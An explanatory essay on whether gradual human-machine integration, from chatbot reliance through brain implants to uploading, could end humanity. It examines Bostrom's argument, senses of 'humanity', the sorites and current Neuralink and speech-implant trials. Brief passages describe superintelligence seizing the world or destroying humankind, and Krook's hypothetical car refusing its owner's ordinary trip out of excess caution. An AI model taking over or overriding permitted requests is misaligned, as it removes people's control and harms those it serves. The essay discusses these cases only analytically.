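# Human-machine integration as an existential risk: could humanity be lost by gradually becoming machines?

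## The argument and its five premises

Human-machine integration ranges from constant reliance on software, through implants and the replacement of body and brain parts, to uploading, the hypothetical copying of a brain's structure in enough detail to run the mind as software. Some writers argue that competition could push people along this range until no one still counts as human. They consider this an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that consciousness and the activities people value for their own sake could be lost in the process. He does not object to machines replacing biology as such.

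Joan is an imaginary tax accountant whose colleagues start using an AI assistant that drafts returns. They finish twice as many as she does, so she gets one too. Some years later the firm's fastest people have a brain-computer interface (a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it). Typing now slows Joan down, so she has an interface implanted. In her sixties her memory begins to slip, and a prosthesis can take over storage and recall. The basic model would give her back the memory she had at thirty, but her employer keeps only people whose model also holds the whole tax code, so she chooses that one. Finally the firm's competitors staff their offices with uploads, who do a week's work overnight, and Joan uploads too. She made all four changes to keep her job, without ever wanting to stop being human, and after the last one her work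 no longer involves any living tissue.

To get from Joan to the whole species takes five premises.

1. **Feasibility.** Machines can take over one human function after another, with no natural stopping point.
2. **Pressure.** At each step, those who integrate further outcompete those who do not.
3. **No restraint.** Neither individual refusal nor collective agreement halts the process.
4. **Loss.** The accumulated steps end with beings who are no longer human in a sense that matters.
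5. **Catastrophe.** That ending is permanent and destroys most of the value the future could have had.

*Conclusion:* human-machine integration leads to an existential catastrophe.

Without the feasibility premise, Joan could run out of upgrades. If some part of accountancy, or of any other paid work, needed a living brain, she would reach a last device and stop there. The pressure premise explains why people with no wish to become machines buy the next device anyway. It has to hold at every step, because the process could end at any stage where further integration brought no advantage. The no-restraint premise is that neither individuals nor governments will stop the process. If Joan refuses, somebody else does her job, and if a country bans the implants, its firms compete with firms from countries that allow them. Without the loss premise, the argument describes only humans with very advanced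 equipment. The catastrophe premise concerns value alone, and a reader could accept the other four and still ask what is so bad about the result.

The premises are worded as predictions, but an outcome does not have to be certain to be a risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counts a danger as a risk if the bad outcome has some subjective probability, given what people know at the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has a probability of 0.8 if the ones before it are true. All five then hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so someone who finds every premise this likely should still think the conclusion less likely than not. If each probability is 0.5 instead, the chance of catastrophe is about 3%, which is still enough to worry about. Bostrom offered his own version of the argument as a "suggestive narrative" and expressly not as a proof.

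### Stages of integration

At the shallowest stage, the machine stays outside the body and the person relies on it. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, gives the example of friends' telephone numbers, which few people memorise now that their phones store them. Devices inside the body go further, and those already in use include pacemakers, cochlear implants that restore hearing, and electrodes in the brain that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Joan's memory prosthesis belongs to a deeper stage, where the device takes over the function of part of the brain instead of assisting it.

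Uploading is the limit of human-machine integration. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom describes two routes to it. Surgeons might replace parts of the brain with prosthetic chips, a few at a time. Or technicians might make a detailed three-dimensional map of a brain's network of neurons and emulate it on a powerful computer, which Bostrom thinks is more likely. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he explains how the mapping would work. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices, and software would then reconstruct the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection.

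If the mapping route is the likelier one, a person who took it would go from wholly biological to wholly digital in one step, and there might never be anyone who turned into a machine piece by piece, as Joan does. This doesn't undermine the argument, which needs only the population to change gradually. Over time, more people reach deeper stages of integration, and each generation takes for granted what the previous one had to get used to.

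The distinction between therapy and enhancement applies across the stages. Therapy restores a lost ability, while enhancement raises an ability above the person's healthy level. The basic model of Joan's prosthesis would have been therapy. The model containing the tax code is enhancement, although the surgery is the same and most of the hardware may be too. The distinction matters to the argument because therapy and enhancement put different pressure on other people. A cochlear implant brings a deaf worker level with her colleagues and gives them no reason to get one, whereas a memory better than any natural memory changes what an employer can ask of everybody. But therapy is how devices of this kind get built, tested and accepted, so a society that permitted only therapy would still be learning how to enhance people.

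Torres draws the boundary elsewhere. Torres concedes that humans have extended themselves with technology since the first stone tools, but distinguishes technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" from those that would turn people into something else. On this view, much enhancement is harmless, and the objection applies only when the result is a posthuman, a being descended from humans by birth, modification or copying whose nature differs too much for it to be called human. Stopping at this boundary is hard because Joan crosses it through a series of purchases, none of which looks very different from the one before.

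### What makes a risk existential

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." He reworded the definition in a paper published in 2013. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the new version, in which an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ..." In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential."

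None of the three requires anyone to die or makes the survival of *Homo sapiens* the test. Ord wants "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to, and Bostrom writes that a species modifying itself out of its biological category "need not be in any sense a catastrophe." Philosophers dispute whether the concept should be defined this way, but if it is, the loss premise does not imply the catastrophe premise without a separate argument that the successors would be worth less than what they replaced.

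Slow endings have counted as existential risks from the start. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. In a *shriek*, a posthuman world realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things people value have completely or almost completely vanished. The first whimper he names is the erosion of humanity's potential, or even its core values, by evolutionary development. Although this might take a long time, he considers it a serious concern for long-term strategy because near-term choices could start a process that nobody could later stop.

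An appendix sets out the reasoning in eleven steps. Human evolution is slow mainly because human generations are long. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost at once, and could redesign themselves before competition forced them to. What succeeds in such a world may differ from what people now value. Those who spend resources on "hobbies", by which Bostrom means anything less than optimally productive, would then fall behind. If the law protected property almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had but shrink as a share of the whole; otherwise they would die out. Only dying out fits the scenario of a world without humans. Bostrom thought that shrinking might also amount to a whimper, depending on how much potential was wasted.

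Discussions of integration usually pay too little attention to the crunch. In Bostrom's scheme, a world that kept people human forever by stopping technology would have suffered an existential disaster, because it would have given up everything a good posthuman future might contain. He says a misguided world government could cause this by ending progress. He therefore counts as existential disasters both one kind of posthuman future and the surest way of avoiding all of them. People who value humanity in its present form will not accept this, and much of the disagreement over integration starts there.

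### From Butler to Torres

In the oldest ancestor of the argument, Samuel Butler foresaw machines enslaving humans rather than merging with them. Butler, then a young man in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. The letter opens by congratulating the age on its mechanical improvements, then considers what they may mean for the human race. Butler argued that machines were evolving too and were "gaining ground on us every day" (quoted in Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*). His contribution was to apply selection to machines and to treat them as competitors of humans.

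In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined machinery inside the body. He observed that people had been altering their surroundings for thousands of years but had hardly begun to alter themselves. He expected the mechanisation of the body and the settlement of space to go together, because conditions off the Earth would favour "mechanized" over "organic" man. This is a kind of pressure premise, with a hostile environment in place of a rival firm. The outcome would be virtually a new species, or several. Bernal admitted that the whole picture seemed unbelievable, but gave it, or something like it, about an even chance. He wrote as a forecaster with a scheme to recommend, and his tone is much less alarmed than Butler's.

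The roboticist Hans Moravec gave humanity's possible successors a friendly name, "mind children", in a 1988 book. Bostrom borrows it when he writes that artificial minds might dominate humanity's more distant future. The metaphor makes succession easier to accept, because children are expected to outlive their parents. The computer scientist Bill Joy took a darker view in a 2000 essay. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, cite him for a group of scenarios in which the human population slowly declines, humans play a smaller role and human values erode.

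Bostrom's 2004 paper gave the fear its modern form. He suggests that competition among uploads might lead to a world of great wealth and intelligence with no conscious beings in it, or one whose conscious inhabitants have nothing to do except work. He insists that it makes "no fundamental moral difference" whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon processors, so the catastrophe in the mindless case would be the absence of conscious machines whose welfare matters. He does not claim that any of this will happen. He is arguing against the belief that evolution can be relied on to keep improving things because it has produced minds and culture so far.

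Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, makes the argument much less cautiously. He argues that constraints of body, mind and environment keep people within a small region of the space of possible minds, and that technology loosens those constraints one by one. Those who shed traits that are no longer necessary then outcompete those who keep them, much as a virus's genetic material in a laboratory dish lost what it didn't need for copying. Some of his examples involve no competition. A person who can edit her own desires might make herself slightly happier on a bad day, find the next change less repellent than it had seemed, and keep going. Bostrom's proposed remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which could steer evolution. Sotala doubts that it would work and expects humanity to vanish.

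*The Fading of Human Civilization* (Yacobi, 2019) focuses more on perception than on rivalry. Change comes day by day, and society adjusts what it considers permissible. Each generation therefore measures change from a new baseline, and people never realise what has happened to them. Longer life, less pain and better thinking all look like benefits, and Yacobi calls some of them so desirable as to be almost inevitable. He discusses competition mainly in terms of its losers, and expects society to treat people without enhanced brains as inferior. He does think something would be lost, because posthumans without biological bodies would not know hunger, fatigue or ageing, would not mature emotionally as people do, and would lack the knowledge of approaching death that, in his view, drives humans to create and to look for meaning.

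Yacobi nevertheless accepts the transformation, because he considers humans biased, shortsighted, quarrelsome and perhaps not the best vehicle for intelligence. If the survival of intelligence requires their complete transformation into rational and unbiased beings, he writes, "then so be it." Other parts of the essay are somewhat in tension with this view. He calls it vital that curiosity, imagination and ethics carry over, but he has just given reasons to suspect that they depend on the body he is prepared to give up. He also maintains that nobody can stop or reverse technological advance, yet he asks for a global regulator with enforcement powers to hold back its riskier branches. Still, his position on the five premises is coherent. He more or less accepts that humanity would be lost, but denies that this would be a catastrophe so long as intelligence continues.

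Torres, writing in July 2026, accepts neither the bargain nor the claim that merging is inevitable. The essay is aimed at technology executives, chiefly Sam Altman of OpenAI, and at the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Altman has presented a merger with machines as humanity's best chance of surviving AI that far surpasses humans, and Kurzweil warns that people who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate." Torres thinks the merger has begun, in a modest way, with students who let chatbots think for them and lonely people who befriend chatbots. For such students, suddenly losing AI might resemble "a serious if reversible form of brain damage."

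The evidence for this is of mixed quality. Torres asked a class of 350 at Case Western Reserve University whether they knew of anyone in it who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. A few notorious offenders would produce the same result, so it doesn't show how many students did it. One undergraduate's account is more useful to the argument. He told Torres that nearly everyone in his pre-medical cohort used AI for most of their coursework because it freed up time for internships. This is hearsay from a single student, but it matches Joan's first step exactly, in which people rely on the machine because others will use the hours it saves. Neither anecdote shows that relying on software leads to implants, or implants to uploading. Torres wants to fight the normalisation early, through boycotts, protest, regulation and even the deliberate poisoning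 of training data, which amounts to betting that the no-restraint premise is false.

### Integration and AI takeover

In an AI takeover, machines eliminate humans or take power from them against their will. Bostrom's 2002 paper clearly separates this from the erosion of values. It classes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind in pursuit of a mistaken goal as a bang, and one that seizes the world to carry out faulty goals as a shriek. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly separate AI that kills for world domination from the gradual replacement of humans. For the gradual case they draw on ecology, where a shrinking niche and strong competitors endanger a species more than predators do. They mention human-robot hybrids in one sentence, as another kind of being that might replace us.

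This risk and AI takeover call for different remedies. To prevent takeover, researchers try to build AI that reliably does what its makers or users intend. Joan's devices already do that. Her assistant drafts the returns she asks for, and her prosthesis stores the memories she wants it to store. The process continues anyway, because the wishes of people competing with one another drive it. Perfectly obedient machines might even speed it up, because they would be safer to put in one's head.

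Some cases fall between chosen integration and takeover. Bostrom describes an upload who improves itself so fast that it outstrips everybody else and then prevents others from uploading. Although the upload began as a human being, the case belongs with takeover because the rest of humanity has no say in what follows. Torres's closing prediction mixes the two, with an elite that merges by choice and a majority that the new order enslaves and then eliminates. Machines could also replace people without merging with them, by doing the work so that human labour loses its value. That prospect can drive integration if people decide that the only way to keep up with the machines is to become more like them. Joan chose every step, in the sense that nobody forced her and she could have said no. A choice between an operation and unemployment may not be free enough to matter, but that would be a different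 wrong from the one a takeover would do her.

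## What it would mean for humanity to cease to exist

According to the loss premise, integration ends with beings who are no longer human in a sense that matters. People seem to understand one another well enough when they worry about the survival of humanity, prosecute crimes against humanity or exclaim "oh the humanity!" at a disaster. But philosophers who write about extinction use the word in many ways, and *‘Humanity’*, a paper that tries to bring these uses together, finds no clear agreement about what the word means. Four senses are enough for the argument about integration.

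In the *species sense*, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*. Implants alone could not easily end humanity in this sense, because they are not inherited. If everyone had a brain-computer interface and a memory prosthesis, their babies would still be ordinary human babies. The species would end if people altered their genes enough to found a new one, or if they stopped having children, perhaps because uploads were creating new people instead. A fairly small group that did neither could prevent this. The smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to persist may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000, according to Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*.

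In the *way-of-life sense*, humans are beings who live more or less as people have always lived. They are born helpless, get hungry and tired, fall in love, quarrel, grow old and know that they will die. Yacobi's posthumans, who would not experience hunger or ageing, would not be human in this sense even if their inner lives were as rich as ours. There is no agreed list of the traits that count, and any list must be broad enough to cover both a medieval shepherd and a modern accountant. Humanity would end when nobody lived a recognisably human life, which could happen well before the species disappeared.

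The *conduct sense* concerns how someone acts. A person weighs reasons, changes her mind and sets her own aims, while a machine does what someone else set it to do. Humanity in this sense would end if nobody directed their own life any more, even if no one had any machine parts in their body.

In the *moral sense*, "human" refers to the capacities that give a being moral standing, such as consciousness, the ability to suffer and the ability to act for moral reasons, whatever the being is made of. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres quotes, use the word in roughly this way, for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Humanity in this sense would end when neither humans nor any of their descendants had these capacities. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is looser still, because it requires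 intelligence but not consciousness. Torres points out that a superintelligence would fit this phrase even if it had killed everyone on Earth, so "humanity" would count as having survived.

### Kinds of extinction

Torres gives a minimal definition of extinction that works with any of these senses. Human extinction has occurred if there were instances of the type "humanity" at one time and none at some later time. Whether it has occurred therefore depends on what counts as humanity. The absence doesn't have to be permanent. If the last people died and a machine later grew new ones from stored cells, humanity would have gone extinct and then returned.

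*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) gives more specific categories. It mentions at least six kinds of extinction and explains three. In *terminal extinction*, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In *final extinction*, it also leaves no successors. In *normative extinction*, there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's wider scheme also includes *phyletic extinction*, in which one species turns into another. This kind most resembles gradual integration.

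Phyletic extinction, also called pseudoextinction, occurs when a species changes so much over a long period that biologists give its descendants a new species name. Unlike in ordinary extinction, such as the dodo's, the line of descent continues, and each generation closely resembles its parents. In a fossil record without gaps, the point at which the name changes is partly a matter of convention.

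Genetic enhancement could end *Homo sapiens* in this way. Uploading fits the pattern less well, because new uploads are created by copying rather than by birth. If the scan destroyed each brain, uploading a population would also leave many dead bodies, and whether anybody had died would depend on whether a person can survive such a change.

Pseudoextinction occurs only if the whole population changes. If only part of it does, the parent species survives alongside the new one. Torres imagines posthumans who keep the remaining "legacy humans" in pens, as we keep sheep, or in their homes, as we keep dogs. Few people would welcome this future, but humanity, in the species sense, would not have gone extinct.

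In Torres's scheme, the type of extinction can depend on whether humanity's successors are conscious. If people edit their genes and connect their brains to the internet until they form a new species, and the last unmodified humans then die, this is terminal extinction but not final extinction. Torres thinks that many transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present limits, would call it a success. But if the successors are not conscious, anyone who believes that value requires consciousness will consider the outcome no better than final extinction. Torres describes a world exactly like ours, in which people do experiments, write poetry and sit in bars, except that none of them experiences anything. The mindless civilisation that Bostrom feared in 2004 is a case of normative extinction.

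Whether normative extinction has occurred depends on what one thinks humanity's successors ought to have. Bostrom requires consciousness and activities worth pursuing for their own sake. Yacobi ultimately requires little more than intelligence, and somebody else might insist on mortality. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a posthuman world and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct, because their ethical views differ.

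### Five hard cases

The table applies the four senses to individuals.

| Case | Species | Way of life | Conduct | Moral standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacemaker wearer | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Cochlear implant user | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Brain in a fully artificial body | Human, just about | Depends on the body | Human | Human |
| Upload with human feelings | Not human | Partly human | Human | Human, if the feelings are conscious |
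| Unmodified person who lets software make every decision | Human | Human on the surface | Not human | Human |

Pacemakers and cochlear implants are easy cases, but they rule out some simple theories. A pacemaker only keeps the heart in rhythm, and its wearer may forget it is there. A cochlear implant affects experience, because its wearer hears everything through a machine. Yet nobody concludes that this makes her less human. Having machine parts, even parts involved in perception, does not count against someone's humanity in any of the four senses.

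A living brain in an artificial body is still made of human cells with human genes, so it belongs to the species until it dies. A population of such brains could have children only if someone had stored eggs and sperm. Each person's way of life would depend on the body's design. A body that let them feel tired and enjoy food would preserve much of their old life, unlike one designed only for warehouse work.

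The amount of hardware in a person does not settle how human she is. The upload is entirely a machine but counts as human in two of the senses that might matter most, while the unmodified person has no hardware in her and fails the test of conduct. A reader who cares most about the species would mourn a world of uploads but might not mind a world of people who obey their software. A reader who cares more about people running their own lives would feel the reverse.

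These conflicts make it easy to switch between senses of "human" within an argument, perhaps without noticing. Someone might use the species sense to argue that integration would end humanity, because uploads have no cells, and then use the moral sense to argue that this would be terrible, by describing a world with nobody conscious in it. The result is frightening but proves very little, because the uploads may be conscious. "Human" has to mean the same thing in the premise that humanity would be lost and in the premise that the loss would be a catastrophe.

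Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless without further details. The speaker has to explain what "human" covers and whether they object to the process of going extinct, with its deaths and suffering, or to the state of being extinct afterwards. If "humanity" means our species, Torres classes people as "pro-extinctionist" if they would let posthumans replace *Homo sapiens*. Those people can reply that humanity would still exist under their broader definition. Each side is right by its own definition, so the definitions don't settle which outcome anyone should want.

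### If no single step ends humanity

Joan's four upgrades were large, but one can imagine dividing her conversion into a thousand tiny replacements, none of which makes a noticeable difference. This produces a version of the sorites, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so it seems that taking grains away one at a time would still leave a heap when only one grain was left. Let H(*n*) mean that Joan is human after *n* replacements.

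1. H(0) is true, since she starts out human.
2. For every *n*, if H(*n*) is true, then H(*n* + 1) is true, since one tiny replacement can't turn a human into something else.
3. Therefore H(1000) is true, and she is still human when nothing biological remains.

This argument would be comforting if it worked, because it implies that no step ends humanity, so no step matters and the loss premise is false. But the same reasoning also works in reverse. If we start with the finished machine, assume that it is not human, and undo one replacement at a time, the premise that one tiny replacement never makes the difference implies that Joan was not human on the day she was born. Reasoning that leads to both conclusions must contain a mistake, and step 2 is the obvious candidate.

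Philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong with the argument. Some think there is a precise last moment at which Joan is human, although nobody could ever find out when it is. Others say there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that Joan crosses it wherever it is drawn, but that no single replacement is the crossing point in every case. A third group says truth comes in degrees. If each replacement removes a thousandth of Joan's humanity, every link in the chain is 99.9 per cent true, which is why each looks harmless, but the small shortfalls add up to the loss of all her humanity. On all three accounts, step 2 is not completely true, and Joan can start human and end up as something else.

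Two things can differ greatly even if the boundary between them is vague. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, but midnight is still darker than noon. Torres objects to Altman's comparison between the energy needed to train an AI model and the food a person eats while growing up, and takes it to imply that humans differ from AI only in degree. Even if they did, the difference could be enormous. People can also draw a line across a vague boundary where one is useful, as the law does by setting a voting age even though people don't mature overnight.

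People who fear integration can also misuse the sorites paradox. It doesn't support the early resistance that Torres calls for, because an early step such as a pacemaker isn't a small part of a catastrophe. Resisting early steps makes sense if they cause later ones, for example by changing what employers expect or what the public finds normal. That claim about how societies behave needs its own evidence.

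Moreover, some steps may be large in the moral sense. If consciousness depends on a particular feature of living brain tissue, a single one of Joan's thousand replacements might end her consciousness. If she went on drafting tax returns and chatting to her colleagues as before, neither she nor her surgeon would report that anything had happened.

### Becoming machine-like without an implant

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that the greatest threat to humanity is that humans will become more like machines. His argument does not depend on surgery. He is concerned with the loss of autonomy, which he defines as a person's capacity to determine the course of her own life, from her own motives and without external control. He also uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An addict who wants a drug but wishes she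 didn't lacks autonomy because she acts on the craving anyway.

Krook makes four assumptions. The first is that people have autonomy, and no reward could make up for losing it. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. The fourth is that institutions will then favour the machines' decisions and resist human ones. After enough of this, people lose the skills they would need to take the decisions back.

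The AI in this story is benevolent and, like Joan's devices, causes trouble by serving people well. Krook compares it to the guardian in a conservatorship, in which a court takes decisions away from someone it considers unable to make them well. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021, while she continued to tour the world. He also imagines a self-driving car that prioritizes safety so strongly that it won't drive its owner to her best friend's birthday party in the rain.

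Some would say that a safer and more comfortable life is worth the loss of autonomy. Krook responds with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were content, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy. But Douglass was correcting observers who mistook misery for contentment, which gives no reason to think that someone who happily follows her software's advice is secretly miserable. Krook needs a stronger claim, that losing autonomy is a terrible loss even for people who really are happy. Many would agree with this claim, but Douglass's testimony does not support it.

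The comparison with slavery also creates a difficulty for the conduct sense. Enslaved people were fully human, which is a large part of why enslaving them was a crime, and Spears did not become less human in 2008. Krook primarily describes a harm to human beings. It would end humanity only if people lost the capacity for self-direction as well as the opportunity to use it. Even then, children would presumably be born able to acquire that capacity, much as the children of people with implants are born without implants.

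Frankfurt's account may also favour Krook less than he supposes. If someone has thought about it and is glad to let software choose her route and her dinner, her second-order desires match her behaviour. Her decision to delegate is autonomous if she can reverse it. The person in the last row of the table fails the test of conduct because she hands over every decision, including whether to keep delegating.

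In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger describe a different route to machine-like behaviour. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person, and Frischmann and Selinger reverse it to ask when people start to behave like simple machines. One of their examples is the online contract, where a website presents pages of terms and a button, and the visitor clicks "I agree" almost as a reflex. The design of the page makes her response automatic and easy to predict, though it doesn't take the decision away from her as Krook's guardian would.

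In the public lecture *Becoming AI*, Jones (2025) suggests why AI might push people further in this direction. If AI cannot share a human form of life, people who want to deal with it fluently must adapt to it. They have already learned to use telephone menus, and now they are learning to write prompts. Jones calls this everyday assimilation, to distinguish it from modifying bodies and brains. Wearable devices such as smart glasses fall between the two, since they stay outside the body but change how the wearer perceives the world.

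None of this is strong evidence that people are turning into machines. People routinely adjust how they speak to suit their listeners, as they do with toddlers and foreigners. Clicking through forty pages of terms one cannot negotiate is sensible, and a person who does it may still agonise for a week over a letter to her sister. For humanity to end in the conduct sense, the reflex would have to spread from chores to the things people care about. Jones does not think this is inevitable. He expects people to be able to resist, and would like them to treat AI as a musician treats a violin.

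### The reply that humans have always been cyborgs

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that joining with tools is part of human nature. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) he argues that human minds have never been confined to the skull, because people think with pens, notebooks and instruments as well as with neurons. The idea goes back to a 1998 paper he wrote with David Chalmers. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address, whereas his friend Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook should count as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. In a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark treats chatbots as a further extension of this kind, and notes that Plato had relayed the worry that writing would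 ruin people's memories.

Torres concedes the point about stone tools and also describes students as integrating AI into their cognitive systems alongside the hippocampus. Clark would say something very similar, but Torres presents this integration as a reason for alarm.

Clark's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that depending on a tool makes a person less human, or that a tool becomes sinister when it is implanted in the skull instead of carried in a pocket. In the way-of-life sense of "human", a person who used no tools at all would be the strange one. The reply is less effective against Krook. Otto consults his notebook because *he* wants to go to the museum. If the notebook chose his destination each morning, and he went, it would be doing much more than storing his memories.

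The reply is weakest when the argument about integration extends to replacing the whole brain and body. Every tool in Clark's history was used by a living human being. People stayed human through thousands of additions, but that does not show that they would stay human after their brains and bodies were replaced. To assume so is to repeat step 2 of the sorites. Clark could object that this misdescribes the self, because he denies that there is a central user separate from the tools. He thinks of a person as a coalition of brain, body and equipment, and a coalition can survive the loss of a member. Even so, *Homo sapiens* would not survive the loss of its last living bodies. Whether the new coalition was conscious, or ran its own life, would depend on how its new parts worked, and we can learn very little about that from the long history of notebooks and stone tools.

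## How far people have been joined to machines so far

No brain implant has yet raised a healthy person above normal human ability. The implants in use restore movement, speech or hearing to people who have lost them. These implants support the feasibility premise for a few functions, but whether it holds for most others is still unknown.

### From electrodes to action

When a person tries to move her hand, neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the movement she intends. A spinal injury can block these signals from reaching her muscles, but the neurons can still fire, and an implanted interface can detect their activity.

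The electrodes have to sit very close to the neurons. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation used by Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. When a neuron fires, nearby electrodes pick up a small change in voltage. A device about the size of a quarter sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.

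A program called a decoder then turns the signals into a command. To train it, researchers ask the person to attempt particular movements, such as following a dot on a screen, and record how the neurons fire during each attempt. In the simplest decoders, the cursor's horizontal velocity is a weighted sum of firing rates, *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ, where each *r* is the rate at one electrode. Training finds the weights that best fit the attempts, and a second set of weights gives the vertical velocity. The person also adapts. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's published results, reports that participants start by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

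Speech decoders work on the same principle but need more steps. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the Connexus implant from the American company Paradromics, which uses more than 400 electrodes. A woman whose disease has left her speech hard to understand tries to make a "p" sound. Her mouth can't produce it properly, but her motor cortex still sends the command. Software identifies the sound from the neural activity, combines sounds into words and words into sentences, and displays the result or reads it aloud. The later steps rely on AI, so some of the fluency comes from the software's model of typical English sentences.

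The decoder only needs a reliable statistical link between neural activity and what the person is trying to do. Engineers can find one without a theory of thought or knowledge of how the brain arrived at the intention.

Electrodes can also send signals in, because a small current makes nearby neurons fire. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve at different points for different pitches. Neuralink's planned device for blind people, Blindsight, would bypass the eyes and optic nerves and stimulate the visual cortex directly. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) describes a system that converts images from a camera in a pair of glasses into patterns of electrical stimulation. Musk has compared the expected early results to Atari graphics. By November 2026 Neuralink had not reported implanting Blindsight in a person. Its evidence came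 from monkeys, which moved their eyes as if they had seen something when the company stimulated their visual cortex.

Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out. A decoder can ignore most of what the brain is doing, but stimulation has to produce activity that the rest of the brain can use, and a current excites whichever cells are near the electrode. Engineers know roughly where to stimulate to make someone see a spot of light, but nobody knows where, or in what pattern, to stimulate to give someone knowledge of a subject such as tax law.

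### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* gives totals of 12 people in September 2025 and 21 at the end of January 2026. Seven of the 21 were operated on in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026 the company said more than 30 people had the implant, whereas Musk had forecast in July 2024 that a thousand would have it by 2026.

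Neuralink's performance figures are impressive, though they come from the company itself. Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second, which rises with speed, accuracy and the number of targets on the screen. An able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10, Tesla Mag reports, and several Neuralink participants have reached that range. One, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Three volunteers in a Stanford study published in 2017 reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Some Neuralink participants also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each assigned to a letter.

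The hardware has been less reliable. Several weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and he lost control of the cursor until engineers changed the algorithm. Popular Science reports that 10–15% of his electrodes worked, compared with 39% of the second patient's. Neuralink says that after it changed its procedure, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious device-related adverse events.

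In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a pivotal trial, the kind meant to produce evidence for approval. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run a trial is not approval of the implant. The announcement did not include the number of participants or how long they would take part.

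Synchron, a Neuralink competitor in Brooklyn, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors push the device, a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, up the jugular vein until it rests over the brain's motor area. Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version and used it to send messages, browse the internet and shop. The company began testing a wireless second version in spring 2026 and then stopped recruiting. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), relaying a report in *Wired*, quotes the company as saying that the cable carrying signals from the implant had underperformed. Synchron said it had found no safety problem and had paused voluntarily.

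The most striking success has been in restoring speech. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, had four small arrays of electrodes implanted in his brain in 2023 through the BrainGate research programme. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reported that the system got 97.5% of his words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. By June 2026 he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

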